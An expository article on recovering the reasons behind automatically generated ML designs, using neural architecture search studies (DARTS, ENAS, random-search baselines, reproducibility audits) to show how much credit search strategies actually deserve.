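# Recovering the reasons behind designs made by automated AI research

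## What is a design rationale, and what does automated research leave behind?

A design rationale is the set of reasons why a design has the parts it has and why the designer chose them over the alternatives. Engineers record these reasons so that whoever inherits a system can tell which of its features matter and which are accidental. In machine learning, the designer is increasingly a program. Since about 2017, researchers have used search programs to design neural networks, and language-model systems now write and test machine learning code with little human help. These methods can produce a design that scores well even though nobody had a reason for its details. Rationale recovery means working out the reasons afterwards from the artifacts the process left behind, such as code, trained models, configurations, logs and written reports.

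### Three questions about one connection

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) used a search program to design a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The program designed a cell, a small block of operations that the network repeats many times. The finished network misclassified 2.76% of the test images, close to the best results of earlier searches, which had used several hundred times as much computation.

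A cell takes the outputs of the two cells before it, passes them through four intermediate nodes and joins the results. Each intermediate node receives two connections, and each connection applies one operation: a convolution, a pooling step, or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. Suppose an engineer who has to modify such a cell asks why one of its skip connections is there, whether it helps, and, if so, why.

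The answer to "why is it there?" is a record of what the search considered, what it rejected and what led to the selection. For DARTS this record can be very exact. Every possible connection starts with eight candidate operations running side by side, one of which is a "zero" operation, meaning no connection. Each candidate has an adjustable number, α, and its share of the mixture is exp(α) divided by the sum of exp(α) over all eight. The program alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights to reduce error on half of the training images and adjusting the α values to reduce error on the other half. At the end, each node keeps the two incoming connections with the largest shares, not counting the zero operation, and the program discards the rest. The skip connection is there because its share was among the two largest. Liu and colleagues also ran the procedure four times from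 different random starts and kept the cell that did best on held-out images, so a full record would add that the connection comes from the best of four runs.

None of this shows that the connection helps. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, tested the assumption that a large α marks a useful operation. In a reduced version of the problem, with only a skip connection and one kind of convolution as options, the skip connection had the larger α on 12 of 14 connections. They then fixed a connection to one operation or the other, retrained the rest of the network until it settled, and measured accuracy. The convolution did better on half of the connections, so α was larger for the worse operation on at least five of the 14. When they instead kept the operations whose deletion hurt accuracy most, the error of the cells that DARTS produced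 fell from 3.00% to 2.61%.

Comparative evidence comes from tests of the chosen option against its alternatives, which show whether the choice helps. The most common such test is an ablation, in which one removes or replaces a component and measures what changes. In *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) took 30 high-scoring DARTS-type designs, each with 16 operations spread over two cells. They disabled the operations one at a time, starting with those that looked least important, and trained each reduced network from scratch. On average, they had to disable six operations before accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. An operation picked at random from one of these designs therefore has a fair chance of having no measurable effect.

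Ablations are easy to get wrong, and the DARTS cell is an example. Wan and colleagues replaced one operation in the cell, and its error went from 2.44% to 2.36% under their training setup. But they also replaced the whole of the second cell, the "reduction" cell that shrinks the image partway through the network, and the difference in error is about the size of the run-to-run noise (a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.1 points). The comparison was enough to show that a simple pattern suffices for a good score, which was their purpose, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the one operation.

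Even if a clean test favours the skip connection, the engineer still lacks a mechanism, meaning an account of why the option works that can be used to predict when it will stop working. One candidate comes from research on residual networks, which are hand-designed networks in which skip connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. It holds that successive layers in a residual network all refine the same estimate, whereas each layer of an ordinary network computes something new from the last. If so, swapping two layers should do limited harm to a residual network but severe harm to an ordinary one. When Wang and colleagues swapped two layers, accuracy in an ordinary network fell from 92.69% to 9.83%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. In a residual network it fell from 93.86% to 83.20%, and in the large mixed network that DARTS trains during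 its search it fell from 88.44% to 81.09%.

On this account, a skip connection should help when it runs alongside an operation that corrects the estimate, and do little elsewhere. Wan and colleagues found this pattern in their high-scoring cells, where skip connections were useful only when they formed residual links. The account also explains the misleading α values. A connection's input is already a fairly good estimate, usually better than the output of any single convolution, so the skip connection receives a large share of the mixture whether or not the finished cell needs it.

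Each part of the rationale can exist without the others. The α values are a record of choice without comparative evidence. Somebody who receives only the finished cell, with no logs, can still remove a connection and retrain, which gives comparative evidence but no record of choice or mechanism. A mechanism is the easiest part to produce on its own. Dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider patch of the image, are on the DARTS list of candidates, and anyone with a textbook could write a sensible explanation of why a given cell includes one. Without a comparison, that explanation is a guess. Wan and colleagues found that in good cells the dilated convolutions and pooling steps almost never mattered, even where a search had selected them.

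### The habit of writing reasons down

People wanted to keep the reasons behind designs long before automated search. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed a notation called IBIS (issue-based information system), in which a design question is an issue, the possible answers are positions, and the considerations for and against each position are arguments. According to *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991), well-funded projects tried IBIS over the following decade at the United Nations, the West German parliament and several other public bodies, but none of the projects got past the pilot stage.

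The effort of recording reasons was part of the trouble, even with improved versions of the notation. In 1985 Raymond McCall asked two classes of about 20 design students each to record their reasons while they planned a shopping centre. The students did so until they began to draw actual buildings, after which it was practically impossible to get them to continue. Fischer and colleagues, including McCall, concluded that a complete rationale is neither possible nor desirable, because designers make some decisions without conscious thought, many decisions are trivial, and recording everything would take up the time needed for designing.

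A second notation, presented in *Questions, Options, and Criteria* (MacLean, Young and colleagues, 1991), lists the key questions about a design, the possible answers (options), and the criteria for choosing between them. For the skip connection, the question would be which operation belongs at that place in the cell. The options would be the candidates on the DARTS list, and the criteria might be accuracy, size and speed. Designers produce this analysis alongside the design itself. It describes the choices around the finished design, and MacLean and colleagues state that it is not a record of the design process. It can include options that nobody seriously considered at the time.

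In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements argued that no software project proceeds rationally from requirements to code, because customers do not know exactly what they want, important details emerge halfway through, and programmers bring favourite ideas from earlier jobs. They recommended faking it by writing the documents that a rational process would have produced and keeping them up to date. They compared this with mathematics, where the published proof is usually far tidier than the first one. Readers of documentation "want to understand the programs, not to relive their discovery". But they also wanted the documents to list every alternative that the designers considered and rejected, with the reason for each rejection. That list preserves the most useful part of the record of choice, and without it readers can mistake the polished account for what actually happened.

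Few projects follow the advice. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) read the commit messages, issue reports, pull requests, reviews and code comments for 63 changes to five widely used open-source Java projects. They found the goal of the change in 61 cases, the need for it in 34, the alternatives in 9, and evidence that the change did its job in 2. They did not search chat logs or mailing lists, which may contain more reasons, but they also excluded sprawling changes and kept those where reasons ought to be easier to find. Missing rationale is normal in software that people write by hand, and any complaint about automated design has to take that into account.

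### How an idea arises and what supports it

Philosophers of science make a related distinction between the context of discovery, which is how somebody came to an idea, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. The terms are usually associated with Hans Reichenbach, who discussed them in 1938, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the underlying thought to the nineteenth century, when many came to accept that an idea's merit does not depend on how its author arrived at it. The record of choice belongs to discovery, while comparative evidence belongs to justification. A mechanism also helps justify a design, and it shows where that justification stops applying.

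The line is less clear for automated search. Bacon and Newton held that following the right procedure was itself a reason to believe the result, and automated search can support a modest version of that view. If a program trained every candidate fully, several times over, and kept the best, its log would contain both a record of the choice and comparative evidence for it. DARTS falls short of this because it ranks operations by α and never trains most of the alternatives.

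History also matters to justification because the best of a thousand noisy scores is probably high partly by luck. To judge a winning score, we need to know how many candidates it beat. Later tests can justify an idea even if it came from a dream, but the score used to pick the winner can't serve as one of those tests.

### The parts of an automated search

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides such a search into three parts, and the division suits automated research in general.

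The search space is the set of designs that the program may consider. People usually define it, and it can be both enormous and narrow. In a DARTS cell, the first intermediate node has one possible pair of inputs, the second has three, the third six and the fourth ten, and each node applies one of seven operations to each of its two inputs. This gives about a billion possible cells, and about 10^18 networks because the program designs two cells together. Every cell has four intermediate nodes with two connections each. Liu and colleagues recorded their reason for keeping two connections per node, which was to make their cells comparable with earlier ones rather than to improve accuracy.

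The search strategy is the rule for choosing which designs to try next. It may breed new designs from earlier ones that performed well, train a second network to propose them, or follow a gradient as DARTS does.

The evaluator is the test or program that gives each candidate its score. The obvious method is to train every candidate in full, but this takes the most computation, so many searches use a faster substitute, such as a short training run or a set of weights that all candidates share. A later survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), notes that when one large network contains all the candidates, strategy and evaluator are inherently coupled. In DARTS, for example, α both steers the search and grades the options. Scores also depend on the training protocol, which includes settings such as the length of training and the distortions applied to the images.

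Several steps in a run involve random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them all. Repeating the run with different seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance. The 2.76% for the DARTS cell is an average over ten final training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. All ten runs used the same cell, so the standard deviation doesn't include variation from the search.

Measuring what a search strategy contributes requires a comparison without it. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, describe how to draw a design at random. For each node in the cell, one lists the permitted inputs and operations and picks among them with equal probability. Random sampling does not select among the resulting designs, so their scores measure the average design in the space. Random search draws many designs, tests them and keeps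 the best, but has no strategy for where to look. Liu and colleagues included a small random search, the best of 24 draws, which reached an error of 3.29% against 2.76% for DARTS. In this comparison, the strategy therefore accounts for at most about half a percentage point, and much of the rest can be credited to the people who defined the search space. In later and larger comparisons, random choice often rivalled elaborate search.

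### Three generations of automation

Neural architecture search (NAS) is automated search for the structure of a neural network, and DARTS is one example. NAS programs build designs by combining components from a fixed set. They output a diagram and a score, but no written explanation of what they are doing.

Code evolution searches over program text instead of a menu of options. A language model rewrites an existing program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further rewrites. The search space is whatever the model can write, although people still supply the evaluator and usually the first program.

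A research agent is a language-model system that proposes experiments, runs them and interprets the results with little human help. It may choose its own comparisons, drop a line of work halfway, and write up the outcome as a paper. It also does part of the evaluator's job by deciding which results count as a success.

The table sets out what each kind of system typically leaves behind, and which parts of a rationale one can hope to find there.

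| | Typical artifacts | Record of choice | Comparative evidence | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS | Final design, search code, sometimes the scores of other candidates | Complete in principle, if code and seeds survive | Scores of rival designs, where somebody kept them | None |
| Code evolution | Successive programs with their scores, the model's comments | The line of descent from first program to last | Parent against child, though one rewrite often changes several things | At most a comment that nobody has tested |
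| Research agents | Code, run logs, notes, a written report | Plans, abandoned attempts and stated reasons | Whatever ablations and baselines the agent ran | An explanation in the report, tested or not |

Researchers often publish less than this. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019 that introduced new NAS methods. Six came with the code for the search and seven with the code for evaluating the result, but none of those seven gave the random seeds. Readers could see each winning design, but in no case could they be sure that rerunning the search would produce it again. By contrast, NAS-Bench-301 is a public collection of more than 50,000 DARTS-type designs with their measured accuracy, gathered by random sampling and more than ten search methods. Wan and colleagues built their analysis on this collection, using the losing candidates, which most searches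 discard, to explain the winners.

Code evolution usually keeps lower-scoring programs, because it builds new programs from earlier ones. But a single step can change several things at once. If a rewrite alters the learning rate, the loss function and the order of the data, and the score goes up, the log shows that the changes helped together, but not which of them was responsible. Finding that out takes separate ablations.

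A DARTS cell comes with no explanation, but research agents give reasons in plain sentences, so a reader can mistake an agent's design for one that has been explained. An agent's report may state why the agent preferred one option, cite an ablation and offer a mechanism, all in the polished form that Parnas and Clements recommended, though possibly without the list of rejected alternatives they also called for. A reader has to check the stated reason against the logs, the ablation against the code and a fresh run, and the mechanism against a prediction that the agent had not already seen come true.

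## Did neural architecture search find better designs than chance, and could its results be repeated?

By the end of 2018, NAS programs had produced networks that scored about as well as the best hand-designed ones on standard tests of image classification and language modelling. Researchers tended to credit the search, but a network's score also depends on the search space and the training protocol, which people design, and the final score alone doesn't show how much each of the three contributed. In 2019, three groups of researchers tried to measure how much the search strategy contributed by comparing it with chance. In the methods they tested, search usually added little. One of the groups also audited 12 conference papers and found that none supplied enough material to reproduce its result exactly. Later methods fixed some of these problems, so the findings below do not describe every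 NAS program in use today.

### Weight sharing and the early comparisons with chance

Early NAS programs trained every candidate network from scratch, measured it and threw the trained weights away. One such search used 450 GPUs (the processors on which researchers train networks) for three to four days. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) introduced weight sharing in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* to avoid this waste. They treated every candidate as a path through one large network. If two candidates apply the same operation at the same place, they use the same weights there.

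Their program, ENAS, alternates between two steps. In one, it trains the shared weights, passing each small batch of training data through a candidate. In the other, it freezes those weights and trains another network, the controller, to propose candidates that score well with them on held-out data. At the end, ENAS draws several candidates from the controller, scores each on a single batch of held-out data, and trains only the best one from scratch. The search takes less than 16 hours on one GPU because ENAS can score candidates without training each one separately.

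Pham and colleagues tested whether ENAS's results came from the search or from the search space. They drew one design at random from each of their search spaces and trained it with the same settings as the ENAS designs. On CIFAR-10, the randomly drawn cells had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for the ENAS cells. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text used to test next-word prediction, the random design reached a perplexity of 81.2, against 55.8 for the ENAS design. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each word, so lower is better. Pham and colleagues concluded that training the controller was crucial to good performance.

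These gaps are large, but each comes from comparison with a single random design. Liu and colleagues made a somewhat better comparison when they tested DARTS. Besides the 24 random designs for CIFAR-10, they drew eight for Penn Treebank, trained each for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the best. It reached a perplexity of 59.4, against 55.7 for DARTS. They noted that random search was competitive on both tasks and attributed this to the design of the search space, though they still reported that DARTS improved on it significantly. Still, eight or 24 draws is a small budget for random search, and nobody had yet shown what a well-run random search could achieve with as much computation as the NAS programs used.

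### A stronger random search

Li and Talwalkar treated NAS as a special case of the older problem of choosing a learning program's settings. Random search was already known to be a hard baseline for elaborate methods to beat on that problem, provided it doesn't waste computation on bad candidates. They therefore combined it with early stopping. Each random design is trained for one epoch, the best quarter are trained for four times as long, the best quarter of those for four times as long again, and so on up to 300 epochs. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average GPU time per design from about four hours to 19 minutes. With a computing budget similar to that of DARTS, the method could evaluate more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 and more than 300 on Penn Treebank.

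They also tested a random search that uses weight sharing. It trains the shared weights on randomly drawn designs, uses those weights to score thousands of further random designs, and then trains the highest-scoring one from scratch. Like ENAS, it saves compute by scoring designs with shared weights, but it has no controller to learn which designs to try. If it does as well as ENAS, the controller can't be the reason for ENAS's good score.

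| Method | Penn Treebank, perplexity | CIFAR-10, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, best of 8 and best of 24 (Liu and colleagues) | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 (best seed 2.85) |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 (best seed 2.71) |
| ENAS, published result | 56.3 | 2.89 |
| ENAS, as tested by Liu and colleagues | 58.6 | 2.91 |
| DARTS, published result | 55.7 | 2.76 |
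| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 (best seed 2.62) |

Li and Talwalkar state that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both tasks, with results of 56.4 against 56.3 on one and 2.85% against 2.89% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 comparison slightly favors random search, because 2.85% is the best of ten training runs of the chosen design, which averaged 3.03%. The ENAS figure is given without an average, so the two methods look roughly level and the comparison can't rank them.

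DARTS still beat the early-stopping baseline on both tasks, but by much less than Liu and colleagues had reported. Its lead shrank from 0.53 points to about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and from 3.7 points of perplexity to about half a point on Penn Treebank. Much of the original gap came from using a weak baseline.

Random search with weight sharing closed most of the remaining gap. It did slightly better than DARTS on Penn Treebank and 0.07 points worse than the rerun of DARTS on CIFAR-10, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between training runs. So it is hard to tell from these results what the ENAS controller or the α values of DARTS contributed.

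The random method did take some tuning, though. Li and Talwalkar tried five successive settings for training the shared weights on CIFAR-10, and the average error of the resulting designs fell from 3.45% to 3.03%. They also used test error to choose among the designs from four trials, a practice Liu and colleagues had avoided. The 2.85% error was the best of six independent repetitions of the whole procedure, which ranged from 2.85% to 3.00% and averaged 2.92%. On Penn Treebank, a second repetition gave 56.5 instead of 55.5, which moved the random method from first place to behind the early-stopping baseline. Li and Talwalkar report all of this themselves, whereas most NAS papers of the time disclosed less.

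### Exact and broad reproducibility

Li and Talwalkar distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. A result is exactly reproducible if someone else can rerun the work and get the reported numbers. It is broadly reproducible if the finding holds when incidental details change, such as the random seed. A program can give the same lucky answer every time it runs with seed 7, so an exactly reproducible result can still be little evidence about the method.

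For exact reproducibility, Li and Talwalkar required the code for the search, the code for training and testing the final design, the seeds for both stages, and documentation of any extra tuning of the final design. None of the 12 papers they audited met all four conditions. Even with a fixed seed, the DARTS code for CIFAR-10 gave different results because of the GPU library and the way the program loaded its data, and they had to change both to make it repeatable. They also trained the published final ENAS design for Penn Treebank with the code that Pham and colleagues had released, but could not reproduce the reported perplexity of 56.3.

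They acknowledge that the results from one part of their own work, the early-stopping search, are not exactly reproducible, even with the code and seeds they published. The search runs on many machines at once and promotes designs as results come in, so its outcome depends on which machine finishes first.

Broad reproducibility takes more computation to establish. Ten of the 12 papers reported only the performance of the best design found, presumably from one run of the search. This is understandable, since the experiments in Li and Talwalkar's paper alone took several months and tens of thousands of dollars. But the best design's performance varies a good deal from run to run, so one run of each method is a poor basis for ranking the methods.

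The independent run of DARTS reached 2.78% and 55.9, close to the published 2.76% and 55.7. Li and Talwalkar found this surprising because one step of the procedure looked unreliable. Liu and colleagues had chosen among the cells from their four searches after training each for 100 epochs. When Li and Talwalkar trained their own four cells for 100 epochs and then for the full 600, the ranking changed. The cell with the lowest error at 100 epochs had the highest at 600 (3.05%), and the best cell at 600 (2.77%) had ranked third at 100. They therefore selected cells after 600 epochs, which took six times as much training.

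Exact and broad reproducibility help recover different parts of a design rationale. Someone who can rerun a search exactly can observe its choices and so rebuild a lost record of them. Without the seeds, that record can't be recovered, even if all the code survives. Broad reproducibility provides comparative evidence about the search method. If fresh runs of a search keep producing good designs, that is some evidence that the method is responsible, but if only one run in ten does, luck is a more likely explanation.

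Reporting has since improved, at least in places. *LESS* (2026), which presents a weight-sharing search that runs in minutes, bases its main comparison on 16 independently seeded searches, followed by a planned replication with eight more. It keeps earlier development runs separate and measures uncertainty across whole searches, not just across retrainings of one finished design. On the paper's main benchmark, the recorded losses fully determine which design the search returns, so anyone with the records can check the choice.

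### Searched designs against the average design

Li and Talwalkar compared NAS with random search. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, began with a lower bar, random sampling with no selection. For each seed, they ran a search program and trained the design it returned. They also drew one design at random from the same search space and trained it in the same way. They used ten seeds per method and trained every recurrent (language) design for 1,000 epochs and every image design for 600. A search does better than chance only if it beats the average of these random designs.

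They tested ENAS, DARTS and NAO. NAO trains a network to predict how well a design will perform, then moves towards designs with better predictions. The p-values in the table come from t-tests comparing each method with random sampling. A small p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the method and random sampling had the same true average.

| | Penn Treebank, perplexity | p | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | p |
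|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 60.13 ± 0.65 | | 96.44 ± 0.19 | |
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 0.73 | 96.79 ± 0.11 | 0.01 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 0.62 | 96.62 ± 0.23 | 0.20 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 0.02 | 96.86 ± 0.17 | below 0.01 |

Yu and colleagues write of the search methods that "none of them significantly outperforms random sampling". This is right on Penn Treebank, where NAO did significantly worse than random sampling, and DARTS did about as well on average but with results that varied about four times as much. On CIFAR-10, however, the statement is inconsistent with the p-values. ENAS and NAO beat random sampling by 0.35 and 0.42 percentage points, and both differences are statistically significant. These gains are small, but random designs already classify 96.44% of the images correctly, so an extra 0.42 points removes about one error in eight.

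The ten random language designs also cast doubt on the early comparison by Pham and colleagues. Their one random design had a perplexity of 81.2. In a similar search space, Yu and colleagues' ten averaged 60.13 and differed little from one another. The best of the ten, at 57.60, was also better than any design that the three search programs found in the same experiment. (That last comparison is a small random search, since it involves picking a winner.)

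Results like these could mean that nearly all the designs in the search space are good, so no search could gain much, or that much better designs exist and the programs fail to find them. To tell which, Yu and colleagues used search spaces small enough for every design to be evaluated. One had only 32 recurrent cells. They trained each cell ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU hours, and then ran three search programs on the same space. None of the programs found the best cell in any of its ten runs, and DARTS never found one of the top five. ENAS returned the same cell every time, with a perplexity slightly worse than the average for the space.

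The image tests used NASBench-101, a public collection that gives the measured accuracy of 423,624 small networks. The best network in it scores 95.06%. Over ten runs of each program, the best network found by NAO scored 93.33%, by DARTS 93.02% and by ENAS 92.54%, so all three programs missed better designs.

NASBench-101 also shows why random sampling and random search need separate names. The average network in the collection scores 90.93%, and the designs returned by NAO, DARTS and ENAS averaged between 91.83% and 92.59%, so all three programs did better than random sampling. Random search draws several networks and keeps the most accurate, so the comparison here is between the best of ten random draws and the best design from ten runs of each program. NAO's best design ranked 19,552nd, inside the top 4.6%. The chance that ten random draws all land below that rank is (1 − 0.046)^10, or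 about 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.24 for DARTS and 0.07 for ENAS. ENAS was thus better than an average draw but very likely to lose to the best of ten. Even NAO's 0.62 has little to do with its strategy, because its final design always came from the pool of random designs it started with.

Looking up accuracies in a finished collection requires no training, whereas ten real draws would each need a full training run. Still, the calculation shows that the programs found worse designs than they would have by drawing ten at random, training each fully, and keeping the best.

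### Why weight sharing misled the search

Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to how the search scores candidates. A search program that scores candidates with shared weights needs those scores to rank them roughly correctly. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that they will. Each set of weights has to serve many designs at once, so a design can't have the particular weights it needs when the others need different ones. The best design may therefore get a mediocre score during the search.

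To measure the damage, one can rank the same designs twice, once by their scores with shared weights and once by their accuracy after separate training, and compare the rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic looks at every pair of designs. If C is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

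τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated rankings. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

Yu and colleagues trained shared weights ten times, using each batch of data to train a randomly chosen design so that none was favored. For the 32 recurrent cells, the average tau was −0.004, meaning that the shared weights ordered about half of the pairs correctly, no better than chance. In the largest set of image networks from NASBench-101, tau was 0.195, or about 60% of pairs ordered correctly. The ranking was better in smaller spaces, and tau was 0.441 with four nodes per cell. The ranking also depended on the seed, with tau for the recurrent cells ranging from −0.116 in the worst run to 0.282 in the best.

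Yu and colleagues did not compute a tau for DARTS because it blends all the options together during the search and so has no separate candidates to rank. Their result does not rule out every form of weight sharing. Gabriel Bender and colleagues reported a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 in 2018, but Yu and colleagues point out that the 2018 work trained the shared weights differently, by randomly dropping paths from the full network, and estimated the correlation from a small sample of designs.

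In the most informative experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the search strategies of ENAS and NAO but replaced the weight-sharing scores with the true accuracies in NASBench-101. The average accuracy of the designs ENAS returned rose from 91.83% to 93.54%, and its chance of beating a random search of ten draws rose from 0.07 to 0.90. For NAO, that chance rose from 0.62 to 0.92. The strategies could therefore learn when they were given accurate scores. Weight sharing had cut the computation needed for NAS by a factor of about a thousand, but it produced scores that barely distinguished good designs from bad ones.

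The logs of such a search therefore need the same caution as the α values of DARTS. If the scores order only 60% of pairs of designs correctly, a higher score explains why the program chose a design but gives almost no reason to think that design is better.

### Eight methods on five datasets

In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) extended the comparison with random sampling to eight methods, including DARTS, ENAS and NAO. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and collections of photographs of sports events, indoor scenes and flowers. For each method, they ran eight searches, drew eight random designs from the method's search space, and trained all sixteen designs with the method's own training code.

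Comparing each method with its own random designs removes any advantage that comes from a better search space or training protocol. The measure they used is the relative improvement

RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r,

where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the designs that the method found and Acc_r the average accuracy of the random ones. For example, with the CIFAR-10 averages that Yu and colleagues obtained for NAO and random sampling, RI = 100 × (96.86 − 96.44) / 96.44 ≈ 0.44. Yang and colleagues happened to get the same value, 0.44, for NAO on CIFAR-10 in their own experiment, with a different search space and different code.

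On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight methods had a positive RI, but none exceeded 0.74. Negative values were more common on the other four datasets. Over all 40 combinations of method and dataset, 13 had a negative RI, which means that the searched designs were worse on average than designs drawn at random. NAO had a negative RI on every dataset except CIFAR-10. The highest and lowest values were both on CIFAR-100, where StacNAS, a descendant of DARTS, reached 2.87 and ENAS fell to −3.44. Only P-DARTS, another descendant of DARTS, had a positive RI on all five datasets, with values between 0.20 and 1.20.

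The drop outside CIFAR-10 probably has to do with tuning. Yang and colleagues took settings that researchers had tuned on CIFAR-10 and used them on the other datasets, changing little except the size of the network. They also noticed that no NAS paper reported how long this tuning had taken. With only eight runs on each side and no significance tests, many of the small positive and negative values could be noise. But a search strategy that worked well in general would not fall below zero a third of the time.

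For ENAS on CIFAR-10, the RI was 0.01, meaning that eight designs ENAS found did practically no better than eight random designs from its search space. Pham and colleagues had reported a gap of more than three percentage points between their ENAS cells and one random draw. Yu and colleagues, who ran ENAS in the DARTS search space, found a gain of 0.35 points. The benefit of a search program evidently depends a good deal on where and how researchers run it, and it is much smaller than originally claimed when they compare against more random designs.

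### The training protocol and the narrow search space

Yang and colleagues noticed that the random baselines of the eight methods differed by more than any method differed from its own baseline, and they suspected that the training protocols were the cause. To test this, they drew eight random designs from the DARTS search space and trained them on CIFAR-10 under ten protocols. The simplest was 600 epochs with no extras. The most elaborate added several common techniques for raising scores, such as blanking out a square of each training image, switching off random connections during training, and applying an automatically chosen mixture of distortions to the images. It also ran for 1,500 epochs and used more channels, which widened the network, so this protocol changed the network as well as the training.

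Accuracy differed by over three percentage points between the plainest and the most elaborate protocol. On CIFAR-10, none of the eight search methods had beaten random sampling by more than 0.69 points. Under the best protocol, the best of the eight random designs reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the highest published result at the time.

Next they drew 214 random designs from the search space and trained each one in full, using the usual DARTS protocol. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The DARTS cell's published error of 2.76%, or 97.24% accuracy, is within one standard deviation of the random average. The best random design did better than DARTS, although the highest score from 214 single training runs is partly due to luck.

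The choice of operations available to the search mattered little. Yang and colleagues assembled a deliberately poor set, replacing the efficient convolutions with plain ones, some of them very large, and drew 56 designs from it. The distribution of accuracies shifted by only 0.18 points. They concluded that most of the performance comes from the hand-designed structure around the operations, which includes the cell and the way copies of it are stacked into a network. The number of cells, which a person picks, also had a much larger effect than the choice among random designs.

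In such a narrow range, chance in training can reorder the designs. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs twice with different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48, which means that about one pair of designs in four switched order. If the noise is approximately normal, an average change of 0.13 points implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.12 for a single training run, half of the total spread among the 214 designs. Even a perfect search strategy would have trouble picking the best design from one training run of each.

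Changing the depth had a similar effect. DARTS searches with a network of eight cells and then builds the final network from 20. Yang and colleagues trained another 32 designs with different numbers of cells and found a tau of 0.54 between the rankings, with some designs moving 18 places. The best design for the small network can therefore be a wrong choice for the large one.

### Where the credit belonged

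Yu and colleagues drew random designs from the DARTS search space and trained them for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10, reaching an average accuracy of 96.44%. Yang and colleagues did the same with a different optimisation method and somewhat different training techniques, and averaged 97.03%. The resulting gap of 0.59 percentage points is larger than any search program's advantage over random sampling in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Comparing a searched design from one laboratory with a random design from the other would therefore not reliably show whether search helps.

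When a paper of this period presented a search strategy together with a high score, much of the credit often belonged to people who had worked out the cell structure, the list of operations and the training protocol, sometimes years earlier and for other networks. The best-supported explanation for why a DARTS cell does well is that nearly every cell in that search space does well when trained the same way. Claiming that the search discovered an especially effective arrangement of operations would require evidence that the arrangement beats the average cell by more than training noise, and in most of these experiments that evidence was weak.

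There may also be no comparative reason to recover for many of the individual operations in a cell, since replacing the entire menu of operations with a worse one loses only 0.18 points. A log may record how the program chose these operations, but a different choice would have worked equally well. This fits the ablations by Wan and colleagues, who could usually disable several operations in a good cell before accuracy measurably fell.

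None of this proves that search is useless. When every design in a search space scores between 96% and 98%, any strategy has little to gain, and ENAS and NAO did beat chance in NASBench-101 once they had accurate scores to learn from. But *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, a survey from June 2026, still describes random search as a strong baseline that often matches or surpasses structured methods on a fixed budget. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search and an evolutionary strategy worked in the same search space on six tasks, and each won three. According to the paper, this suggests that the space contains many strong designs, so the credit again belongs to whoever or whatever constructed the space. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language-model systems that search over code.

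Wrongly crediting the search for a network's performance also leads engineers to look for the reasons in the search logs, which record the program's choices. The decisions that mattered more were made before the search began. The reasons for those decisions are in older papers, if anyone wrote them down, and in the memories of the people who tuned the training code.

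## When does architecture search beat chance?

Nearly every design in the DARTS search space does well on CIFAR-10, so a search method's tie with random search there is weak evidence about search in general. Most negative results come from small datasets and a few narrow spaces. In wider spaces, search has beaten chance by margins well above the noise when the scores guiding it were reasonably accurate.

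### How the spread of a search space changes the result

Random search is hard to beat partly because the percentile rank of its best draw doesn't depend on how many designs the space contains. The best of 19 random draws falls, on average, at the edge of the top 5%, whether there are a million designs or 10^40. But the accuracy gap between the top 5% and the best design varies between spaces.

Imagine two search spaces, each with a best design that scores 98% accuracy. In the narrow space, accuracies are spread evenly from 96% to 98%, and in the wide one, from 58% to 98%. Suppose a search strategy reliably returns a design at the edge of the top 1% in either space.

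| | Narrow space | Wide space |
|---|---|---|
| Average design (random sampling) | 97.00% | 78.0% |
| Best of 19 random draws, on average | 97.90% | 96.0% |
| Search strategy | 97.98% | 97.6% |
| Lead of search over random search | 0.08 points | 1.6 points |

The strategy is equally good in both spaces, but its lead is 20 times larger in the wide one. Training noise in Yang and colleagues' experiments was about 0.12 points per run, so a study with a few runs per method would report a tie in the narrow space.

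The survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* gives another reason random search does well. Performance usually depends on only a few of the available settings, and random search tries many values of each.

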